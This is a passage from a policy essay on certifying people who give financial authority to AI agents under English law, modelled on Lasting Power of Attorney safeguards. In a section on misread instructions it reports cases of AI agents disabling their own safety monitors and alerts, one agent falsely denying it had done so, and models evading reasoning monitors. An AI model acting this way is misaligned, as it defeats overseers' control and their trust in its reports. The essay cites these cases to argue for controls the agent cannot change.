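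UK regulators have recognised part of this problem. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Its discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that businesses should help consumers fully understand what they have delegated. It also calls for clear thresholds for when an agent must get a person's approval.

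That leaves the explaining to a business that usually wants the customer to agree. An LPA certificate comes from an outsider who can refuse to sign, and neither AP2 nor South and colleagues' scheme has anyone in that role.

### Can an AI system be an attorney?

An AI system can't be an attorney under an LPA, because section 10 of the Mental Capacity Act requires an attorney to be an adult individual or, for property and financial affairs, a trust corporation. An attorney could use an AI agent to pay the donor's bills, but would generally have to make the decisions themselves.

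The more basic obstacle is that AI systems have no legal personality, as the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) explains. They can't own property, make contracts in their own name or be sued. Legal systems have granted personality to companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. The Commission discusses extending it to some AI systems, an option it calls potentially radical. In July 2025, however, it thought it unclear whether any system was advanced enough. If Parliament did grant AI systems personality, it would still have to amend section 10 before one could be an attorney.

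An "AI agent" is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, and some person or company has to answer for what it does. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under a senior judge, published its final statement on accidental harm, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement's main conclusion, as reported by the law firm Freshfields, is that English law can generally deal with such harm without a special regime for AI. The more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The Law Commission still sees a risk of "liability gaps", in which an AI system causes harm and nobody is liable.

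Recent guidance mostly applies existing law to the businesses involved. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible if their agent does something illegal. The DRCF members' joint statement in October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains how existing law applies to personal agents. Their joint letter to ministers in November (2026) sets out what they expect of firms that launch such agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the letter's complaint that firms' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open". He adds that, as far as he knows, no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services for citizens.

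The FCA set out its own expectations a week later in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. But English law has no prescribed form for giving an AI agent authority and does not require an outsider to confirm the user's understanding.

### An illustrative certificate

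The following design is an original illustration, built from the parts of an LPA. No regulator or company has adopted it.

Most permissions are trivial and easy to reverse, so requiring a certificate for every one would be excessive. A certificate could be required only if an agent can move more than £50,000 in a year without the user approving each transaction, or can sell or mortgage a home. The limit would depend on what the agent can do rather than what the user owns, so a rich user who lets an agent spend £500 a month wouldn't need a certificate. It would apply to all of a user's agents combined, because otherwise someone could give ten agents £40,000 each without a certificate.

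**What the certificate would say.** The certifier would state that, in their opinion, when the user signs:

- the user understands what the agent is for, what it can do without asking, how much it could lose and how to stop it;
- nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to induce the user to grant the authority, either in person or through the design of the agent or its app;
- the permissions in the system match the summary that the user has read, and the certifier knows of nothing else that would make the grant invalid.

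The wording on pressure goes further than the LPA's because the product itself can put pressure on the user. The CMA warns that agents may steer people through manipulative design, particularly if they pursue a commercial objective, and that personalised steering may be hard to see. The wording on permissions addresses the translation errors that South and colleagues describe. A certifier can't inspect software, so the developer would have to produce the summary directly from the settings and be liable if it was wrong.

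Regulation 8 allows a person to certify on the basis of either acquaintance with the donor or professional expertise. Acquaintance alone seems too little for grants of authority to AI. Most people have some idea of what a daughter could do with access to a bank account, but a friend may know no more than the user about what an AI agent can do. The design keeps both routes but requires every certifier to pass a short test, undergo a criminal records check that covers former names, and join a public list. The records check would have caught Cornford, but it would also put off some friends who would have been good certifiers.

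These would be disqualified:

- the developer of the agent, and its staff;
- the seller, and anyone else who earns a fee or commission if the user agrees;
- anyone who can give the agent instructions, or who stands to gain from what it does;
- family members of the user or of any of these people;
- an AI system from the same developer.

Relatives would remain barred from certifying because a son may have set up the agent on his mother's phone and may be controlling it. An AI system from the agent's developer might share the agent's faults, and the developer would profit if the system approved the grant. A rival developer's system could help by asking the questions and keeping a transcript. A person would still have to sign, since a court can question a person about their opinion and a regulator can remove them from the list of certifiers.

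An AI agent's authority would take effect only on registration, as with an LPA. The register would record the user, the agent, the version of its underlying model, the limits, the expiry date and the certifier, as well as refusals. The delegation token could carry the registration number, and banks would reject transactions above the threshold from an agent without a number. The law would have to require banks to do this, because otherwise the number would be optional.

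A waiting period of seven days, instead of the OPG's four weeks, might be enough, with notice to up to two people the user chooses. During that week the agent would need approval for each transaction, so the user would see what it tends to do before letting it act alone. The user could withdraw without telling anyone.

This certificate would expire after 12 months, unlike an LPA, which has no expiry date because donors make it for a time when they may be unable to renew it. If a user develops dementia, nothing in AP2 or in South and colleagues' tokens would reveal it, and an agent with a valid token would carry on as before. The old enduring power had the same weakness. The expiry date would require somebody to talk to the user at least once a year. A user who wants arrangements that outlast their capacity would still need an LPA, and the attorney could then decide whether to keep using an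 agent.

A higher limit, a new kind of transaction or a new underlying model would require a fresh certificate, but a routine security fix would not. A developer can replace an agent's model overnight and keep the same name, whereas an attorney can't hand the role to a stranger. Developers would be tempted to call every change minor, so the requirement should apply automatically. South and colleagues' agent token can already carry documentation of the system, so a new model version recorded there could suspend the larger permissions until someone certified them again.

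In a firm, the certificate would instead be about the employee who approves the agent's settings, and pressure might come from a manager who wants the agent running quickly. The certifier would have to be independent of the project and preferably of the firm.

### A refusal over £400,000

Suppose Alan, aged 68, has £400,000 in savings from the sale of his business. An app offers him an agent that would manage all of it for a year without consulting him. He goes to Farida, an accountant on the list of certifiers.

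Farida reads the summary first. The agent could move money between savings accounts, open new accounts in Alan's name, and buy and sell shares and funds. She then sees Alan alone and asks him to leave his phone in another room.

She first asks Alan what the agent is for. He says it will keep his savings in whichever account pays the most interest, which is correct but incomplete. When she asks what else it could do without checking with him, he says "nothing". She asks how much he could lose. He thinks the worst he could get is a slightly lower rate, because his money is in protected savings accounts. He hasn't realised that the agent could put all £400,000 into shares.

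Alan knows which company runs the agent and how to switch it off, and he wants it because he keeps forgetting to move his money when a rate ends. But he wrongly assumes that switching it off would also undo anything it had bought. When Farida asks whose idea the agent was, he says the app had suggested it every day for a fortnight, each time with a figure for the interest he was losing. She doesn't think this amounts to undue pressure, since Alan found the messages useful and felt free to ignore them, but she records it.

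Farida refuses to sign because Alan is wrong about the most dangerous thing the agent could do, even though he has mental capacity and nobody has bullied him. She records the refusal and her reason on the register, where a second certifier would see them.

She then explains the summary to Alan, who decides that he doesn't want the agent to buy investments at all. He removes that permission and comes back the following week. This time he can describe what the agent may do and name a risk, that it might lock his money away for years to get a better rate. He says he has told it not to use any account with a term over 12 months.

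Farida asks Alan to show her where he set that limit. He typed it into a conversation with the agent, but it doesn't appear in the permissions. South and colleagues consider such instructions too unreliable to be the only safeguard. Alan adds the limit to the settings, the app produces a new summary, and Farida checks it with him and signs.

### How many hours would it take?

The OPG's 1,589,500 applications in 2025 to 2026 show that certification can operate on a large scale. The work that certificates for AI agents would create depends mainly on the threshold. The estimate below covers individuals in England and Wales, not firms, and rests on these assumptions:

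- About 5 million people, roughly one adult in ten, let an agent move money without approving each transaction.
- Half of them could move more than £1,000 a year this way, 20% more than £10,000, 5% more than £50,000 and 0.5% more than £250,000.
- Each user above the threshold needs an average of 1.5 certificates a year. Everyone needs one because of the expiry date, and half need another after a change.
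- A certificate takes one hour, including reading the summary and writing notes.
- A full-time certifier works 1,600 hours a year.

| Threshold | Users above it | Certifier hours a year | Full-time certifiers | Certificates compared with LPA applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 2,500,000 | 3,750,000 | 2,344 | 236% |
| £10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 938 | 94% |
| £50,000 | 250,000 | 375,000 | 234 | 24% |
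| £250,000 | 25,000 | 37,500 | 23 | 2% |

The shares of users above each threshold are guesses, and the results change in proportion to them. If three adults in ten used such agents, every figure in the table would triple. Some users would also set their limits just below the threshold to avoid needing a certificate, which would reduce the certification work and probably those users' exposure too.

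With a £10,000 threshold, the scheme would need almost as many certificates as the LPA system. It would be harder to staff, because it couldn't rely on untrained friends and its users would return every year. With a £50,000 threshold, the volume looks manageable. If certifiers charged £100 each time, users above the threshold would pay £37.5 million a year in total, or £150 each on average.

The least certain assumption may be how often developers replace their models. If they replaced them every three months and each change needed a full certificate, the work at the £50,000 threshold would rise from 375,000 hours to a million. Using a 15-minute follow-up call for three of the four changes would reduce that to 437,500 hours. But the call would have to cover what the new model does differently, and the certifier would need to get that information from the developer.

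## Would a certificate protect people who hand authority to AI?

Alan's two meetings with Farida might have cost him £200. In return he learned of a risk to his savings that he had missed in the app's summary.

### The case for a certificate

An app can ask for consent when the user is keenest, but someone who first has to book an hour with an accountant has time to change their mind. Medical research offers some support for this. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises a 1998 review of 14 studies, which suggested that people who get more information and more time to reflect agree to take part less often. This finding doesn't show whether the time or the information made the difference.

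The certifier's questions matter because people are poor judges of what they have understood, and can tick a box marked "I understand" in good faith when they don't. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study from Romania, found a gap between how well people thought they had understood a consent discussion and how well they actually had. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) describes a study in which most patients misunderstood some part of their discharge instructions, and most of those patients didn't realise it.

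Farida's notes would also be useful later because they record what Alan thought the information on the screen meant, which is the evidence the court lacked in *RI*. A payment mandate records only what he saw. Notes from many certifiers could also reveal a badly designed product. If 40 users of the same app all believe that switching it off reverses its purchases, the developer needs to rewrite the summary.

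Finally, Farida is answerable for her opinion. She also has less reason than the developer to want Alan to go ahead, provided she charges the same fee if she refuses to sign the certificate.

AI users are in a better position than many LPA donors, because they normally keep their capacity while the authority is in use. Each evening Alan can look at what the agent has done, and he can cancel its authority if he objects. If Farida wrongly refuses him, he can try again next week.

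These advantages also make the certificate less necessary, because a user who can watch and cancel will correct some misunderstandings without help. But he has to be watching, and an agent can make a hundred trades while he sleeps.

### Evidence from medicine

No published trial appears to have tested independent certification for people who give authority to AI agents. Medicine has the most evidence on whether checking people's understanding improves it.

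Many people consent without understanding what they are agreeing to. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of studies from 1961 to 2006 in which only 50% of patients and research participants understood the risks of the study and 44% understood that they could withdraw.

One way to improve on this is "teach-back". A doctor explains the operation, asks the patient to describe it in their own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again until the description is right. Seely and colleagues recommend starting with a remark such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that the patient doesn't feel stupid.

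In 2010 Fink and others published a randomised trial of this method with patients awaiting one of four operations, including hip replacement and gallbladder removal. All the patients gave consent through a web-based program. For one group, the program also prompted the doctor to test the patient on the essential points before the patient signed, and to explain again where necessary. These patients answered 71.4% of 23 to 26 questions correctly, against 68.2% for the others. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03), but it amounts to less than one extra correct answer.

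A trial with spinal surgery patients had a more lasting result. Kesänen and others gave some patients a true-or-false test of 27 questions, sent them the corrections, and had a nurse phone to talk through what they knew. On entering hospital, on leaving and six months after the operation, these patients did better than those who had only the routine preparation. It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the test and how much from the nurse, but a certificate would involve both questions and conversation.

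Nishimura and colleagues reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent to medical research, all from randomised trials. Only three used a test with feedback. In one trial of 100 elderly volunteers, those who had to repeat the quiz up to three times if they got something wrong scored 89%, compared with 69% for those who didn't have to. The other two trials had 24 and 32 participants, all with mental illness. Scores rose by about ten percentage points in each, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

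Longer conversations also helped, with a pooled effect of about half a standard deviation. In the largest of these trials, cancer patients who had an extra phone call with a nurse scored 83%, compared with 66% for those who didn't. Improved consent forms had a larger pooled effect, although fewer than half of the individual forms made a significant difference. A developer has to write a clear summary only once, but someone has to spend time on every certificate.

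People can also score well without fully understanding. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants got about 90% of the factual questions right, but only about 35% of them correctly answered the one question that required an inference. One question is a small sample, but the result suggests that a quiz can measure whether people remember the words without showing whether they can apply them. Alan might correctly answer that the agent can buy shares but not realise that this could put the money he needs for a new roof at risk. Farida should therefore ask him what would happen to his plans if the market fell by a third.

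Together, the trials suggest that an hour with a certifier would improve most users' understanding somewhat. They don't show that it would prevent bad decisions, because they mostly measured test scores.

### Evidence from finance

British investors already have to pass a test of understanding before they buy some risky products. The FCA's discussion paper *Expanding Consumer Access to Investments* (2025) describes the "appropriateness test", which requires a firm selling without advice to assess whether the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. For many complex investments, a customer who fails gets a warning, and the firm can go ahead if the customer still wants to buy.

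The rule is stricter for products such as cryptoassets and peer-to-peer loans, where the firm can't process the order until it has assessed the product as appropriate for the customer. Customers who fail can try again, but after two failures they must wait at least 24 hours before each new attempt. The FCA's *Assessing appropriateness* (2024) suggests question topics for shares and bonds that are hard to sell, including whether the customer knows they could lose all the money they invest.

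The weakness is that the firm writes and marks the test, and earns money if the customer passes. The FCA often finds that firms set tests of different standards for the same investment. In its 2024 survey, 26% of people with high-risk investments said they had little or no willingness to take risks, up from 23% two years earlier, even though the FCA tightened its rules in 2022. That is only a rough measure of the tests, since some of these people will have bought before the change or chosen products the stricter rules don't cover.

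Some investors can avoid much of this protection by declaring that they are wealthy ("high net worth") or experienced ("sophisticated"). Nobody has to check declarations of experience, and the FCA has seen evidence of people being coached to make false ones. Only one in five adults with high-risk investments remembered being asked, the last time they invested, which category they belonged to.

In Gilchrist, Hayes and colleagues (2022), *To certify or not to certify*, FCA researchers tested ways to make these declarations more honest. Participants in an online experiment decided whether to certify themselves as eligible for a high-risk investment. The researchers then added one obstacle after another:

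1. boxes to tick for the particular criterion the person met;
2. a space where they had to type evidence, such as their income;
3. simpler text about the risks;
4. a delay of 15 seconds;
5. an extra page on which they accepted the risks.

In an experiment reported in *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022), more than half of those who saw the standard form certified themselves as eligible, though about 16% of people in a separate survey said they were. Tick boxes and a request for evidence reduced the proportion, but it stayed well above 16%. Simpler text, a delay and an extra page made no further difference. The whole experiment had 8,094 participants, none of whom was risking real money.

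This evidence is fairly encouraging for certificates, because a certifier also asks people to do more than agree. Short pauses look unpromising, although a week's wait might work even though 15 seconds didn't.

Another of the FCA's experiments, with 4,008 people, compared clear information with various obstacles. A short page of questions and answers about the risks accounted for most of the effect, and the tick boxes and text boxes added little. A fair test would therefore compare a certificate with a well-written summary that every user gets for free, because today's permission screens are too easy to improve on.

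### Does the certifier know the agent?

A mother who appoints her daughter as attorney may have watched her handle money for thirty years, but Farida has no such experience of Alan's agent and may understand it no better than he does. Even its developer may not know how it will behave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and restored it only after adding new tests, monitoring and controls. If OpenAI's own tests missed these failures, an accountant with a two-page summary can't be expected to predict such failures.

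But Farida doesn't have to predict them, just as an LPA certificate provider doesn't have to predict whether the attorney will stay honest. She only needs to know what the agent can do and how much Alan could lose, which she can learn from the permissions as long as the bank's software enforces them. She could also ask him about the uncertainty, since a user who says "it's been tested, so it won't do anything silly" hasn't understood what he is signing.

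This answer works only if the limits hold. If an agent can get round them, Farida and Alan will both be wrong about the worst case.

### What if the agent changes?

The agent that Alan authorises in March may run on a different model by June. The change log in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra gives some idea of the pace. OpenAI added a section on two related models on 22 September 2026 and another on "dots", a line of always-on agents, a week later.

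OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. It also found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. A certifier who was satisfied with the old model therefore couldn't assume that the new one was safer or more dangerous.

The design requires a new certificate for each new model, but frequent renewals would make users stop paying attention. Developers could let users keep the old model, with security fixes, until their certificate expires. Supporting old versions for up to a year would cost money, but a user with £400,000 at stake might well pay for it. In any case, if the limits stay the same and the bank enforces them, changing the model doesn't change the most Alan can lose.

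### When an agent misreads its instructions

Alan could understand every permission and still find that the agent had interpreted an ordinary instruction much more broadly. Two cases that OpenAI described in October 2026 show how this can happen. Both involved agents doing internal coding work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. The agent had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched Slack, a workplace chat service. It treated this as a reason to switch off the automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team.

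OpenAI discovered the other case three days later. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra was assigned to move a program and removed the program's monitoring so that the code would match an example it was copying. The agent then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed the monitoring.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be an example of "benign" over-persistence but that it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times notes that OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. We can't tell from these reports how often this happens, because OpenAI didn't say how many jobs went normally.

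A certificate would have made no difference in either case. The person who told the agent not to send messages presumably knew what they meant. Similarly, Alan might tell his agent not to bother him while he is on holiday, and the agent might turn off the warnings about large losses. Farida could not have prevented that by questioning him, however long she spent.

The protection has to come from controls the agent can't change. If Alan's bank sends the warnings and blocks transactions above the limit, an agent that misreads an instruction can do less damage. Before she signs, Farida could ask who sends the alerts and whether the off switch works without the agent's cooperation. She couldn't certify that the agent will interpret Alan correctly, and the certificate shouldn't imply that she has.

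### When certifying becomes routine

Under the workload assumptions, a full-time certifier would hold about 1,600 of these conversations a year. After several months of this repetition, she may ask the questions without paying attention to the answers.

Medical staff seem to have this problem without noticing it. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding, but most of them did this by asking whether people had any questions, which is not much better than X asking KA whether she was happy. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found that nobody confirmed understanding in nearly 83% of them. Seely and colleagues cite a 2019 study of junior doctors who thought they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time.

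Competition could make this worse for AI certificates. Users who want their agent quickly will look for a certifier who always says yes, and developers may recommend one. The FCA's experience with firms that mark their own customers' tests suggests that certifiers' standards would diverge.

However, the same junior doctors used teach-back 53% of the time after training, so the habit can improve. Recording the conversations would help, especially if a regulator listened to a random sample. The regulator could also send actors who give Alan's original answers and see how many certifiers sign. With 200 such visits a year, it could estimate, to within about seven percentage points, the share of bad grants that certifiers catch. Nobody has a comparable figure for LPAs.

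A high threshold also gives certifiers more reason to concentrate, because they know that every client could lose at least £50,000. A low one could fill their day with small grants of authority, such as grocery budgets.

### Pressure that comes from the market

The certificate covers pressure from a person or from the design of an app, but competition may also make a user feel that she has no choice. Suppose Nadia runs a small wholesale business, and her competitors have AI agents that change prices and order stock overnight. She would rather make those decisions herself, but she thinks she will lose her customers if she is always twelve hours behind, so she hands the decisions over to an agent.

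Nadia understands exactly what the agent can do and nobody has bullied her, so her certifier should sign. Refusing because of economic concerns would only leave her worse off than competitors whose certifiers were willing to sign.

This probably doesn't make her consent defective. People take jobs because they need the money and donors make LPAs because they are getting old, and the law doesn't treat either as undue pressure. Nadia needs a rule that also binds her competitors. If every wholesaler had to have a person decide on orders above a certain size, she could do so without losing business, at least to firms in the same country.

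Certificates could supply some evidence for such a rule, though they wouldn't fix the problem themselves. If certifiers asked why people wanted an agent and half the owners in a trade gave Nadia's reason, a regulator would know that consent did little to restrain delegation in that trade.

### Can sound grants add up to a bad result?

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental AI development could erode human influence over the systems that run society, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe. They argue that ordinary trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without hostile AI or any single transformative advance.

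Applied to certificates, the argument is that each grant can be sensible even if their combined effect is not. Nadia gives an agent control of her ordering, and her suppliers and bank make similar grants. Each of them understands the grant they made and could cancel it. After some years, few people may still know how to do the work, and anyone who cancels alone will go out of business. None of them agreed to that outcome, and no certifier was asked about it.

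*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also suggests that much of the protection against a gradual loss of control would have to come later, from how society integrates AI and whether people's economic needs are met, because no single agent or event causes such a loss. A check at the moment of signing comes too early to provide that protection.

The scenario is open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a related account by Kasirzadeh, points out that such scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. But however likely catastrophe is, testing whether a person understands the grant they are making can't show what the combined effect of many such grants will be.

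LPAs have largely avoided this problem because their attorneys are mostly different people, so authority isn't concentrated in anyone's hands even with more than ten million powers registered. A million AI agents, however, might run on a few companies' models and make the same mistake at the same time.

The register is the most useful part of certification. A regulator could use it to see how much authority people had handed over, in which trades and to which models, and could then set a limit or require firms to keep trained staff. But the register would omit grants below the threshold, and many small grants could matter as much as a few large ones.

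### How many mistakes would a certifier catch?

The balance between stopping bad grants and obstructing good ones depends on three numbers. None of them is known for AI agents, so the figures here are assumptions.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for certificates and 5% of them, or 500, don't understand what they are granting. Also suppose that certifiers refuse 60% of those 500 and wrongly refuse 2% of the other 9,500. They would then stop 300 people who don't understand the grant, pass the other 200, and refuse 190 people who do understand it.

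In general, if *N* people apply, a share *u* don't understand, certifiers catch a share *c* of those and wrongly refuse a share *f* of the rest, then:

- bad grants passed = *N* × *u* × (1 − *c*)
- good grants refused = *N* × (1 − *u*) × *f*

The table shows the results under different assumptions. The last column is total fees of £1 million (£100 for each applicant) divided by the number of bad grants stopped.

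| Assumptions | Bad grants passed | Good grants refused | Share of refusals that are correct | Fees per bad grant stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% don't understand, 60% caught, 2% wrongly refused | 200 | 190 | 61% | £3,333 |
| Only 1% don't understand | 40 | 198 | 23% | £16,667 |
| 50% don't understand | 2,000 | 100 | 97% | £333 |
| Certifiers catch 90% | 50 | 190 | 70% | £2,222 |
| Certifiers catch 90% but wrongly refuse 10% | 50 | 950 | 32% | £2,222 |
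| Certifiers catch 20% and wrongly refuse 1% | 400 | 95 | 51% | £10,000 |

With the original figures, certification reduces the share of bad grants among those that go ahead from 5% to 2.1%. This would be an improvement, but a bank that saw a certificate still couldn't assume that the user had understood.

The result depends most on how many users misunderstand what they are granting. The rate in the first row may be too low, since only half of the people in the consent studies understood the risks. If AI users are like them, the certificate seems a small burden for what it prevents, and even careless certifiers would stop many bad grants. If a good summary has already reduced misunderstanding to 1% of users, more than three-quarters of refusals would be mistakes.

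Wrong refusals cost people little if they can come back. If all 190 people wrongly refused in the first row paid for a second meeting, they would spend £19,000 in total, compared with £1 million in fees. Those fees would be worth paying if one in 15 of the bad grants stopped would otherwise have lost its user £50,000. That is plausible for someone like Alan but very unlikely for someone with £2,000 in the account, which is another argument for a high threshold.

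The calculation treats all misunderstandings as equally dangerous and equally easy to find, which probably makes certifiers look more effective than they would be. A misunderstanding is harder to detect in a user whose nephew has coached him for a week than in one who is merely confused, and the coached user may have more to lose.

### Alternatives to a certificate

Other safeguards limit the harm without requiring the user to understand much. Here is what each might do for Alan.

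| Safeguard | How it would help Alan | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | The agent can put no more than £20,000 into investments, so he can't lose more than that on them | He could give several agents £20,000 each |
| Reversible actions | Each purchase waits 24 hours, and he can cancel it | He has to look, and some deals can't wait |
| Expiry date | The agent loses its authority after a year unless he renews it | It can lose the money in the first week, and he may renew without thinking |
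| Later audit | A reviewer checks its transactions every month | The money may already have gone |
| Certificate | He learns before he starts that it can buy shares | It doesn't control what the agent does afterwards |

**Spending limits** have the clearest advantage, because they work even when the user has misunderstood everything else. They also seem to reduce people's own spending. Hayes and colleagues describe a study in which bank customers set a card limit and received a phone warning when they reached it. They had to dismiss the warning before spending more, and they spent less as a result. An agent's limit should block the payment, since the user may not be there to see a warning.

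Limits are harder to enforce across several companies. The FCA requires firms to warn ordinary investors not to put more than 10% of their net assets into high-risk investments, but it doesn't require them to check what a customer holds elsewhere, and says doing so might be disproportionate. A combined limit on all of Alan's agents would need his bank, or a register, to keep a running total.

Only some of the tasks people give an agent can be reversed. An agent can easily move savings back from one instant-access account to another, but it can't undo a completed house sale or recover a payment from a fraudster who has already withdrawn the cash. The FCA requires a 24-hour cooling-off period for many high-risk investments, and the same delay could apply whenever an agent pays someone new.

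**Expiry dates** are common where somebody's fitness for a role may change. Financial firms must certify that certain employees are fit and proper, and under the FCA's rules a certificate can last at most 12 months. For an AI agent, a payment mandate that ends with the purchase is better still. But if users can renew with one click, they will soon do it without reading the prompt.

**Audits** can find problems that nobody foresaw when the user signed, such as a change of model or an instruction the agent misread, but they can't be the only safeguard. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions as it works and can stop a conversation. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The October cases also show that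 an agent shouldn't be able to switch off its own auditor.

A low limit and a delay on new payees would protect most users more than an hour with Farida would, and would cost almost nothing. The certificate makes most sense for people who want to remove those protections. Each user's agent could start with a limit of £50,000 a year, which the user could lower freely but raise only with a certificate.

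The FCA's rules for investors already work in roughly this way, since wealthy or experienced people can give up protections. But investors can certify themselves, and many did so wrongly in the FCA's experiment. An independent certifier would be a better check than the user's own signature, even if she caught only 60% of the mistakes.
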